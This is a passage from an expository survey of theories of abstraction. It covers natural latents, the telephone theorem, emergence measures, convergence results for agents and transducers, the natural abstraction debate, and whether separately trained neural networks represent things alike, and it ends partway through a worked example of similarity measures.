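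Effective information is more useful to someone who wants to control a system. An experimenter who can put the chain into any of its eight states can reliably bring about only two outcomes, staying among the seven or staying in the eighth. The macro-level description has exactly those two options. It also takes far less data to learn, because a modeller has to estimate only two independent transition probabilities after merging the states, instead of 56.

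## Redundancy and synergy: which summaries can be recovered from the parts

An observer rarely sees a whole system. One biologist may record from some of an animal's neurons while a colleague records from others, and they can compare results only using features that each can work out from their own recordings. Closure and effective information don't identify such features, because both compare a macro-level with the complete micro-level. Information about a feature is redundant if an observer can recover it from any one of several parts, and synergistic if recovering it requires several parts together.

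### A coin and a staircase light

A coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. One person watches ten flips and another watches the next ten. If each guesses the bias from the face that came up more often, and guesses at random after a tie, each is wrong about 0.09% of the time. The initial uncertainty about the bias is 1 bit, and either batch alone reduces it to 0.0027 bits.

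A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when the switches are in different positions. Logicians call this function of two bits exclusive-or. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, someone must see both switches to guess better than chance whether the light is on, and can then be certain.

Partial information decomposition splits the information two parts give about a feature into four amounts: redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, and synergistic. Researchers can measure only three quantities, the information from each part alone and from both together, so they have to define one of the four amounts separately. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner report a proof that no definition of redundancy satisfies all the conditions people have wanted from it.

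The choice of definition hardly affects the results for these two examples. Once one batch of flips is known, the other adds only 0.0027 bits of information about the bias. This gain is the other batch's unique information plus any synergy, so nearly all the information the batches provide about the bias is redundant. For the light, neither switch alone provides any information, so the whole bit is synergistic.

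### The telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and it usually comes out garbled. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) applies this idea to physical systems. A toaster's temperature affects a distant thermometer only through the layers of air in between, so each layer is like a player passing the message from one neighbour to the next.

The theorem concerns messages M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on that form a Markov chain, and assumes that M₁ carries a finite amount of information about M₀. There are then functions f₁, f₂, ... with two properties:

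1. fₙ(Mₙ) tells as much about M₀ as the whole of Mₙ does.
2. fₙ(Mₙ) settles down, so that far along the chain its value hardly changes from one message to the next.

To prove this, let fₙ(Mₙ) be the best forecast of M₀ from Mₙ. This forecast has the first property by definition. By the data-processing inequality, the information about M₀ can never increase along the chain. It also can't fall below zero, so the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. That loss equals I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁), the information about M₀ that Mₙ would add for someone who already has Mₙ₊₁. Once the loss is close to zero, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ must lead to nearly the same forecast.

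So at a great distance, an observer can learn about M₀ only from something that each layer passes on almost perfectly. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of individual molecules, while the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. These are the quantities physicists use to describe the gas.

Storing information redundantly is one way to make it last. Suppose people in a line pass along a yes-or-no message, and each reports the opposite of what they heard 10% of the time. After n people, the message is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is only 55% after ten. Now replace each person with a row of 21 people. Everyone hears the whole previous row and passes on the majority answer, again with a 10% chance of error. The majority changes about once in 740,000 steps, so after 1,000 rows it is still right 99.9% of the time.

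Even this message disappears eventually, because the number of people per row is fixed. *The Telephone Theorem* gives an example in which information lasts forever. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then cuts two to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old pieces each time. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ². The average length in the first generation has error variance σ²/2, the next generation adds σ²/4, and the total never exceeds σ². The average length is therefore always at least as informative as one direct measurement of the original string. If each string were copied only once, the variance would grow by σ² each generation.

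A reader's comment under *The Telephone Theorem* calls the mathematics rather tautological, since it amounts to saying that a forecast of M₀ is enough to forecast M₀ and that information loss can't continue forever. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares also thought the technical ideas in Wentworth's work on abstraction were oversold. The reader's comment is fair to the theorem itself. The interesting claim is that the surviving summary is small and simple, like the energy of a gas, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. The function fₙ gives a probability for every possible value of M₀, which could be a very long list. Wentworth later agreed that he had been overexcited when he presented the claim about small summaries as nearly proven.

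Chan and colleagues also object that the theorem describes an infinite limit, while people use abstractions at ordinary distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase this information long before it reached another galaxy. Similarly, the message passed along rows of 21 people is reliable for thousands of steps but lost in the limit. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and his later work replaces the limit with explicit error terms.

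### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts with two observed parts of the world and a latent variable, which a modeller posits to explain them. The variable mediates between the parts if they are independent once it is known. It is redundant if it can be determined from either part alone. A natural latent meets both conditions.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of it. A thermometer in either region gives the temperature, and an observer who knows it can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other. Similarly, a coin's bias is approximately a natural latent for two batches of its flips.

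Write H(R|L) for the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains for someone who knows L. The central result is that for any L and R,

H(R|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

The first term on the right measures how far L falls short of mediating, and the other two measure how far R falls short of being redundant. If all three are small, L nearly determines R.

To prove it, split the uncertainty about R into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave:

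H(R|L) = I(R;X₁|L) + H(R|L,X₁)

The last term is at most H(R|X₁), because knowing L as well can't increase the average uncertainty. For the other term, note that R and X₂ together tell at least as much about X₁ as R does alone:

I(R;X₁|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(R;X₁|L,X₂)

The last term is the information X₁ adds about R when L and X₂ are already known. It can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about R, which is at most H(R|X₂). Adding up the terms gives the result.

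For the coin, let R be the bias and let L be any variable that makes the two batches independent. L then leaves at most 0 + 0.0027 + 0.0027 = 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so someone who knows L can guess the bias with less than a 0.3% chance of error, whatever else L contains.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. Let R be the face that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, mostly because of nearly fair coins. Their general formula doubles the larger redundancy error, which gives a bound of 0.12 bits. The inequality above gives 0.058 bits because the first batch determines R exactly.

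A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label the same information.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. If each person sees one flip of the coin instead of ten, the two flips match 82% of the time, so a modeller needs a latent variable to explain them. But one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bias. An exact natural latent exists only if each part determines the same quantity and the parts are independent given that quantity.

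In the eight-state chain that Hoel used to illustrate causal emergence, the system moves at random among seven states or stays forever in the eighth. Either the present state or the next one is enough to tell whether the system is among the seven, and given that, the two states are independent. The two-state description is therefore an exact natural latent between the present state and the next. In the system with two four-state cycles, the current position within the cycle also helps to predict the next one, so the cycle alone is not a natural latent between consecutive states. After 50 steps, the starting position is almost useless for predicting the state, but the starting cycle still helps, so the cycle is very nearly a natural latent between states that far apart. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever some features of a system change much more slowly than the rest.

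### What one agent can guarantee about another

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when two people with different internal models can translate between them. Suppose Alice thinks the coin has one of two biases, while Bob thinks it comes from one of four factories, two that make coins favouring heads and two that make coins favouring tails. They make the same predictions about the flips. Bob's latent variable mediates between the batches, so it must nearly determine Alice's, and it does, because the factory determines the bias. Alice's doesn't determine Bob's, because his also distinguishes between factories whose coins have the same bias.

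Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if hers is redundant, meaning that she can recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. She needs to know only that Bob's model makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ as hers and explains how they are related. No weaker condition on her variable would give this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. If he uses X₁, for example, it explains the relationship because X₂ provides no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so she must be able to recover it from either one.

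The agreement about predictions is essential. If Bob thinks that every coin is fair, the two batches are already independent in his model, so he needs no latent variable and nothing in his model corresponds to the bias.

The theorem's guarantee can also weaken when two learners only nearly agree, as Wentworth has acknowledged. Suppose Alice and Bob both think that two records are blank 99.9% of the time. Alice thinks that otherwise they contain the same random message of 1,000 binary digits, while Bob thinks they contain two unrelated messages. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The message is an exact natural latent for Alice. Bob needs to know only whether the records are blank, which leaves an average of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's message. If they had agreed exactly, the theorem would have guaranteed zero uncertainty. Learners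 can therefore disagree little overall but greatly about rare events, which limits what the theorem guarantees for real learners, who never agree perfectly.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker kind of redundancy. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", describes both kinds, and a reader's comment there illustrates the difference. A bathroom's temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose that once we know whether the mirror is foggy, we learn nothing more about the temperature by checking for goose pimples, and vice versa. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, even though we can't determine it exactly from the mirror. A deterministic natural latent can be determined almost completely from each part alone.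 In this example, it would be whether the temperature is above the point at which the mirror fogs, provided that goose pimples appear or disappear at the same point.

A deterministic natural latent is more useful for comparing agents because it is nearly a function of the observations, so Bob can compute it within his own model. Using a stochastic latent requires a further assumption about how Alice's latent variable and Bob's are related once both have seen the data. But stochastic latents are easier to find in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

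In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in which the errors grew at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, and nobody could repair it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reported partial progress in January, including limits on the errors of some very simple deterministic latents. The theorem about translation did not depend on the failed proof, because Wentworth and Lorell state it directly for deterministic latents.

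Lorell's *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) presented a new proof on 11 August 2026. Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observed variables with finitely many values, there is a function g of the observations such that

H(g|X₁) + H(g|X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|g) ≤ C × [I(V;X₁|X₂) + I(V;X₂|X₁) + I(X₁;X₂|V)]

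for every latent variable V. The left side is the total error of g as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of V as a stochastic one. The proof gave C = 1,771. People in the comments reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and another result there puts the best possible constant at no less than about 1.95.

A proof written by AI may establish something slightly different from what people wanted. In this case, a commenter had independently written the conjecture in Lean by hand, and the new proof, with a little extra code, also proved that version. The result therefore looks secure, but Lorell didn't publish a prose explanation, so the proof gives little insight into why the claim is true.

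The size of C matters in practice. The coin's bias is a stochastic natural latent for two batches of ten flips, with a total error of 0.0054 bits. With C = 1,771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 9.5 bits, which is useless because a summary that ignores the flips has an error of only about 1 bit. With C = 96, the guarantee is about 0.5 bits. A summary that records only which face came up more often in the first batch has an error of less than 0.03 bits.

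Comments on Lorell's *Redux* also rule out a stronger version, in which g must mediate at least as well as V. Suppose two bits match 90% of the time, and V copies the first bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. V has a redundancy error of only 0.005 bits and mediates very slightly better than a constant. A function of the bits can't be blank at random, so it must either be constant, and mediate slightly worse than V, or have a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 produced this counterexample, and the person who proposed the stronger version accepted it.

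### Emergence as synergy

Fernando Rosas and several co-authors took almost the opposite approach in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They count a macro-level feature as emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts. Their practical test compares how well the feature V predicts its own next value with how well the parts X₁, ..., Xₙ predict it one at a time:

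Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V next)

If Ψ is positive, the feature is emergent. Unlike effective information, it needs only observations of the system, without any interventions.

For example, two animals might each visit one of two feeding sites every day. Each is equally likely to be at either site, but if they are together today, there is a 90% chance they will be together tomorrow, and if they are apart, a 90% chance they will stay apart. Knowing whether they are together today gives 0.53 bits of information about whether they will be together tomorrow, while knowing only one animal's position gives none. Ψ is therefore 0.53 bits, and an observer who studied each animal separately would miss the pattern.

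A search for natural latents between the two animals would miss it too, because their positions on any one day are independent and there is nothing for a latent variable to explain. In a system with a lot of redundancy, Ψ can be negative even if some synergy is present, because the test subtracts the shared information once for every part. Suppose ten thermometers all show whether a room is hot or cold, and the room never changes. The shared reading carries 1 bit of information about its own future, but so does each thermometer, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9.

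Errors in reading the parts matter less for a redundant feature than for a synergistic one. If someone reads ten copies of one bit and gets each wrong 10% of the time, the majority of the readings is wrong only 0.09% of the time, and more copies would reduce this further. If they instead read ten independent bits with the same error rate and work out whether the number of 1s is odd or even, they are right only 55% of the time, and more bits would bring this closer to the 50% they would get by guessing.

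Redundant summaries are therefore the better choice for observers who see different parts of a system, or who want to describe it to each other. Synergy is useful for finding out whether a group has organisation that its members don't show individually, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature is interesting. For example, if the ring of cells whose parity never changes starts in a random state, no single cell predicts the parity at all. Ψ is then 1, the highest value possible for a feature with two equally likely values.

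A summary can be synergistic across one set of parts and redundant across another. If the two animals always stayed together or always stayed apart, and otherwise chose their sites at random each day, observers who each saw both animals on a different day would agree on whether the animals stayed together. That fact would be an exact natural latent between the two days, but an observer who saw only one animal would learn nothing about it.

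### Choosing the parts

Chan and colleagues make the related criticism that the result of Wentworth's approach depends on how someone divides a system into variables. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of some point, so you can tell from either particle's position which side the other is on. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them instead. This description contains the same information, but the redundancy between the variables can vanish.

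Wentworth replied that physics gives a preferred way to divide the world. Things mainly affect their neighbours, so it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as a part and not to mix the states of distant regions. How someone describes the inside of one region doesn't change what it shares with others. One of the critics remained doubtful, because the centre of mass of many particles mixes distant regions and is still a reasonable variable.

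Dividing a system by location seems to work well for gases and gears, where an observer's instruments also cover one region at a time. It gives less guidance for an agent's beliefs or the members of a group, where the parts that matter may not be near each other in space. The size of the parts matters even in simple cases. One roll of a loaded die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, so Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 rolls as two halves instead of 1,000 separate parts.

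Another criticism is that entropy ignores how hard something is to compute. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can determine the input completely, so the input has zero entropy given the output, even though nobody can work it out. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variable determines Alice's, but not that either of them could find the translation. Sutter and colleagues found a similar gap between maps that exist and maps that anyone can find when they matched neural networks to algorithms. Wentworth agreed with this criticism, and the 2025 theorem does not address it.

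### Condensation

The directory entry *Natural abstractions* lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) in the same line of research. The paper is about how to organise information so that one can answer different questions without reading more than necessary. The organised information is like a filing system in which each file's label shows which observations the file helps to reconstruct.

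Suppose two records share one bit and each has one more bit of its own. Each record then holds 2 bits, and together they hold 3.

| Filing system | Bits to read for one record | Bits to read for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one file | 3 | 3 |
| One file per record | 2 | 4 |
| One file for the shared bit, one for each private bit | 2 | 3 |

Only the last system is as short as possible for every question. Its shared file is the natural latent. Eisenstat argues, roughly, that if two filing systems for the same data both come close to this ideal, their contents must correspond. Wentworth and Lorell wanted the same kind of guarantee.

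Condensation also covers cases in which different observations share different information. If there are three observations and each pair shares a separate bit, no information is common to all three, so they have no natural latent, but a filing system with one file for each pair is still ideal.

Synergy remains an obstacle. In the staircase light example, the two switches and the light are three records of 1 bit each. Any two are independent, so sharing a file between them doesn't help. The records therefore need three separate files, 3 bits in total, even though any two records determine the third.

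## When theory predicts that learners will share abstractions

Two agents could share a natural latent without either of them using it. Each agent forms its own coarse description of its surroundings, as Flack's macaques did when they summarised their fights in a signal. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, very different agents will form many of the same descriptions. The hypothesis has three parts:

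1. The world allows low-dimensional summaries, meaning that a few quantities capture most of the information that is useful for predicting things elsewhere.
2. Many kinds of learner find these summaries and use them.
3. People use them too, in everyday concepts such as "tree" and in science.

The first part could be true without the second. A gas has a temperature even if no animal near it tracks temperature. Learners could also agree for reasons that have little to do with the world, such as having similar brains. The formal results mostly concern the second part, and each needs strong assumptions to guarantee agreement.

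### Agents with different goals

*Natural Abstraction*, an online essay about preferences over information, starts with a simple model. An agent sees which of several states the world is in, records a message, and later chooses an action using only that message. There are fewer messages than states, so the agent has to record the same message for some different states. Its utility depends on its action and the true state.

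Suppose food is on the left or the right and a hawk is near or far, which makes four states. An animal with only two messages should record where the food is if it cares only about food, and whether a hawk is near if it cares only about hawks. In this model, every way of merging states is best for some utility function.

The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that summary M is at least as good as summary N for every utility function if and only if someone who has M can produce N from it, perhaps by adding random errors, without looking at the state again. Anyone who can do this can do at least as well with M as with N, because they can produce N and act on it.

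The proof of the converse starts with the set of all behaviour patterns that M allows, where a pattern gives the probability of each action in each state. Agents can choose between patterns at random, so the set is convex (it has no dents). If N allows a pattern outside this set, a flat surface separates that pattern from the set. The surface's tilt defines a utility function for which N is better than M.

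Blackwell's ordering does not rank most pairs of summaries. A record of which of four patches has food holds 2 bits and a record of whether a hawk is near holds 1, but an animal that cares only about hawks prefers the second. If two summaries merge states in different ways but use the same number of messages, neither is better for every agent.

To get more agreement, *Natural Abstraction* first supposes that all the agents care about the same part of the world, such as tomorrow's weather, and that their observations are only evidence about it. The agents can then merge any observations that give the same probabilities for the weather, much as computational mechanics merges histories into causal states. If they have enough messages to give each merged group its own, the same summary is ideal for all of them. With fewer messages, they disagree again about what else to merge.

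Agents can agree even with few messages if they also share a means of getting what they want. One of the essay's examples works like a cupboard with two locks, either of which opens it. The old lock has four possible codes and jams 1% of the time, while the new one has five and never jams. An agent sees both codes, records a message and later tries one code in one lock. If the cupboard opens, the agent takes whichever prize it likes.

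| Messages available | Chance of success if it records the old lock's code | Chance of success if it records the new lock's code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 100% |

With five messages, an agent that records the old lock's code can use the spare message for one of the new lock's codes, which raises its chance slightly. Whatever prize they want, agents with four messages should record the old lock's code and agents with five should record the new lock's. The two codes are unrelated, so the summaries share no information. In another of the essay's environments, all agents agree with four messages, disagree with five to 13, and agree again at 14.

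Agreement among agents with small memories doesn't guarantee that an agent with a larger memory will agree with them. Wentworth has argued that memory may matter less than this implies, because an agent can use an abstraction without storing all of it. For example, people can reason about the DNA that trees of one species share without remembering the sequence. *Natural Abstraction* describes this as plausible but notes that nobody has yet modelled the extent of this effect.

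The essay also considers what most utility functions prefer, since agreement among all of them is a strict requirement. Roughly, a summary that lets an agent bring about more outcomes does at least as well on average, if the average treats all outcomes alike. This supports only the claim that some abstractions are usually better than others, which the essay calls obvious. Predicting that most agents will settle on a small number of abstractions would require assumptions that the model leaves out, such as that things mainly affect their neighbours and that computation uses resources.

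### Agents that cope with change

An agent that has to do well in many altered versions of its environment can ignore less about that environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that one can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from an agent's choices if the agent does nearly as well as possible after each of a large set of changes to the environment.

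The measure of an agent's performance is its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The agent faces interventions that change a variable by a rule depending only on that variable's own value, such as fixing, shifting or reversing it. It also faces random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which intervention it faces but cannot practise in the new conditions.

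For example, a forager has to decide whether to walk to a wood for mushrooms. Finding some is worth 1, and a wasted trip is worth −1. An experimenter waters the wood with probability q and otherwise removes any mushrooms. The forager knows q but not which of these the experimenter did. If mushrooms grow in a watered wood with probability p, the trip has an expected value of 2pq − 1, so an ideal forager goes whenever q is above 1/(2p).

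An observer who sees the forager start going at q = 0.625 can work out that p is 0.8. Suppose the experimenter keeps the wood dry instead of watering it, and the forager starts going at q = 0.83. Mushrooms must then grow in a dry wood with probability 0.6, so the observer can tell from the forager's choices that water makes mushrooms more likely. If shade merely caused both damp ground and mushrooms, watering the wood would make no difference, and an ideal forager would start going at the same q in both cases.

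If the forager's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may start going a little too early or too late. The observer can then say only that p is between about 0.76 and 0.84 in a watered wood and between 0.57 and 0.63 in a dry one. The observer can still tell that water matters, but would miss a difference between 0.8 and 0.78. Similarly, Richens and Everitt's reconstructed model is exact when there is no regret, but otherwise it may lack weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

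Their proof applies this idea to every variable that influences the agent's utility, including those the agent never observes. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the forager's walk doesn't affect the weather, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. It also excludes finely tuned environments in which a variable's effects happen to cancel out. They expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change the environment.

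If two agents meet these conditions and their utilities depend on the same variables, their choices determine the same causal model, even if they want different things. This is not quite convergence on an abstraction, because the variables are given in advance and each agent has to know how all the relevant ones work, rather than summarising them. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent stores what it knows, since a huge table of what to do after each possible change would satisfy the conditions too.

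Whether an abstraction is good enough also depends on the range of changes an agent must handle. Total cholesterol is a good enough guide for a doctor who sees only diets that keep LDL and HDL in their usual ratio, but not for one who has to advise on any diet. Real agents cope with only some changes, and Richens and Everitt expect such agents to have learned only part of the causal model.

### Models that behave alike

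Two learners' models may make the same predictions but have different parts. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies when such models must be similar. A transducer is a model with hidden states. When it receives an action, it produces an observation and moves to a new hidden state, possibly at random.

One of his examples is a machine with two states and two actions, "continue" and "stay". Starting in the first state, it outputs 0101... for as long as the action is "continue". "Stay" outputs the current state's digit without changing the state. A four-state machine behaves identically but has two copies of each state. Merging each pair of copies turns it into the two-state machine, and the merged states pass the row-sum test for every combination of action and output. The larger machine is therefore a redundant version of the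 smaller one, and the two clearly share a structure.

That doesn't always work. Suppose a system first outputs a dollar sign, then outputs either all 0s or all 1s with equal probability, regardless of the actions. A three-state machine can do this by tossing a coin during the first step and storing the result. A seven-state machine can toss two coins during the first step. One action then reveals the first coin, the other action reveals the second, and the machine repeats the revealed digit forever.

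Nobody could tell these machines apart by using them. But the seven-state machine has a state in which one action would produce 0 and the other would produce 1, and the three-state machine has no such state. Cifuentes proves that no other machine can serve as a common simplification either, even approximately. If we map both machines onto a third and measure the error by how far the probabilities for a single step can differ, the error for at least one of the two is at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

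The difference disappears in linear transducers, which replace the hidden state with a list of numbers. Each action-output pair has a fixed matrix that multiplies the list, and a weighted sum of the resulting numbers gives the probability of all the outputs so far. A linear version of the seven-state machine can track the probability of each state. After the dollar sign, the four results of the two coins are always equally likely, so the troublesome state never occurs by itself and needs no counterpart. Both machines reduce to the same linear transducer with three numbers.

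In general, the smallest linear transducer for a given behaviour is unique, apart from the choice of coordinates. Cifuentes shows that it is also stable. If two systems' output probabilities differ by at most a small ε, a linear map translates between their smallest linear transducers with an error of at most Cε, where C depends on the behaviour. For the two-state machine, his formulas allow C = 6, as long as ε is below about 0.3.

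The condition on ε is strict because it covers sequences of any length. A copy of the two-state machine that makes a random mistake in 1% of steps has a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps, so its behaviour doesn't count as close. The guarantee also applies only to the smallest transducers, but a learner may store more than it needs.

Another way to restore a common structure is to allow only hidden states that give no information about the future beyond what past observations give. The smallest such model is the ε-machine from computational mechanics, but a small change in the process can change it abruptly. For example, a process might behave like fair coin flips except that it outputs 0 forever if the first ten flips are all 0. Its probabilities differ from those of fair coin flips by less than 0.1 percentage points, but its ε-machine needs an extra state that always outputs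 0. Matching that state to a fair coin produces an error of at least 0.5. Cifuentes restores stability by requiring the two systems to make similar predictions after every possible history, however rare.

Linear transducers don't need this requirement because the numbers in the list shrink as the history becomes less probable, so disagreement after a rare history adds little to the error. Two learners can therefore have nearly identical linear models and still disagree completely after rare histories. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour linear transducers, since their internal states are also lists of numbers, but he knows of no experiment that has found one inside a network.

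### The world or the learners?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes shared abstractions almost entirely to similarities between the learners. Its main example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each randomly black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while another scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle.

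If both players have to use short programs, the first will probably sort pixels into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle. These categories are unrelated, since half of the rim and half of the middle lie in the top half. A third player with unlimited memory could list what to do at each pixel and use no categories. The essay argues that learners also need similar senses and surroundings to share abstractions. For instance, a learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. With all these conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical abstractions.

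A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it requires only some of these similarities. Learners need mostly the same environment. Learners with different senses need to be more capable before they agree, but they can still share concepts for things they can't sense directly, as people found the concepts of radio waves and infrared light useful without being able to see either. Their goals and constraints can differ, as long as these reward general-purpose ability and the learners achieve it. A less capable learner may use only some of the natural abstractions. A learner can also do without them, but only by using vastly more computation or data, or by making worse predictions.

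The pixel game is also an odd place to look for natural abstractions, because the pixels start out independent and a natural latent would have no correlations to explain. Another commenter pointed out that the categories come from the scoring rules, not the grid. If both players shared one grid, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. This would give the hypothesis only limited support, because the other player's goal would then be part of the environment.

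*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, takes a position between the two. It compares learning to evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast, but that shape also depended on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look quite different. Similarly, the essay predicts that learners will form similar abstractions when they have similar data and face similar pressures, and that some of this agreement will disappear when either changes.

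Some pressures that lead learners to the same abstractions are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so learners benefit from compressing what they know. An apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict what it will do. The essay therefore predicts that even aliens will have concepts of objects and arithmetic, but that they will share concepts such as money or promises only if they study people.

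*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws its evidence that shared abstractions are fragile from image classifiers. A network can agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make it classify an apple as a toaster. Stanislav Fort and a co-author trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. Fooling these networks requires changes that people also recognise, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that it looks like a snowy mountain. The paper concludes that whether a network learns human-like visual concepts depends partly on its design.

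The essay is mainly about the concept of goodness in AI systems. A system's concept might match people's in most situations but differ when the system optimises hard for it. A defender of natural abstractions replied that "good" is probably not a natural abstraction anyway. The defender thinks the pressures that matter are to predict well and to save time and memory, which all learners share. If learners had to share more than these pressures to form the same abstractions, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting.

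Commenters also disputed whether similarity depends on the learner. Colours that lie close together in one coordinate system can lie far apart in another, so learners that measure similarity differently might group them differently. The reply was that information theory doesn't depend on coordinates. If someone draws points from two sources and then stretches and bends the picture until no clusters are visible, the shortest description of the points still involves two sources. This reply addresses changes of coordinates, but not learners that observe different things.

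### Observations that would separate the views

If two similar networks trained on the same data form the same abstraction, all three views can explain it. A better test would keep the environment the same and give capable learners different goals, senses or designs. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, their abstractions should become more alike as the learners become more capable. If shared abstractions instead come from the learners being alike, these learners' abstractions should stay different. The defender who replied to *Abstractions are not Natural* agreed that it would count against the hypothesis if learners with different goals and constraints did not converge.

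The experimenters would have to decide beforehand what counts as capable, for example by setting a standard on tasks that none of the learners had practised. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain away any failure to converge by saying the learners weren't capable enough.

The defender also predicted that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so learners shouldn't use a continuous range of slightly different ones. One could test this by changing the pixel game so that the top two rows always start in one random colour and the bottom four in another, and by letting players see only a few pixels at a time. Different players would score points for different regions, with the boundary shifted by one row from one player to the next. If every player kept track of the colours of the same two blocks, that would support the prediction. If each player's categories followed its own boundary,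 they would reflect its goal more than the grid.

The requirement that image classifiers give consistent answers at several resolutions may be a peculiarity of design, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes. But it also reflects the fact that an apple is still an apple when seen from further away, which a sufficiently capable learner might discover without the requirement. One test would be to give classifiers without it more data and computing power. If they became as hard to fool as people, that would favour natural abstractions. If they still mistook apples for toasters, the convergent abstraction hypothesis would be the better explanation.

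## Do separately trained networks represent things alike?

Researchers can look for shared abstractions by comparing the internal states of neural networks trained by different teams. When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, its activity at any layer is a list of numbers, called its representation of the input. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, and the third number in one has no particular connection with the third number in the other. Researchers therefore usually compare which inputs each network represents as similar. If two networks both give sparrows and robins similar lists, and give cars quite different ones, they agree in this respect even if their numbers differ.

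### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the present debate by proposing that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are both partial records of one scene, so a network that models either well enough should end up modelling the scene.

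Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect separately trained networks to represent things alike. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best one. Networks, especially larger ones, also tend to fit their data in simple ways, which leaves fewer possible solutions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on data from different senses may agree less, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

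"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while weak models differed more from one another. The paper then compared vision models given images from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models also represented as similar. Agreement was highest for CLIP, a family of vision models trained on images together with text, and fell when CLIP models were trained further to classify images.

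### Two measures of similarity

Suppose two networks each represent six things by a single number.

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0 | 0 |
| Robin | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
| Van | 11 | 21 |
| Oak | 20 | 10 |
| Elm | 21 | 11 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used for their main results, is the average share of each item's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common:

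score = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to i in network A. With k = 1, in both networks the sparrow's neighbour is the robin, the car's is the van and the oak's is the elm, so the score is 1.

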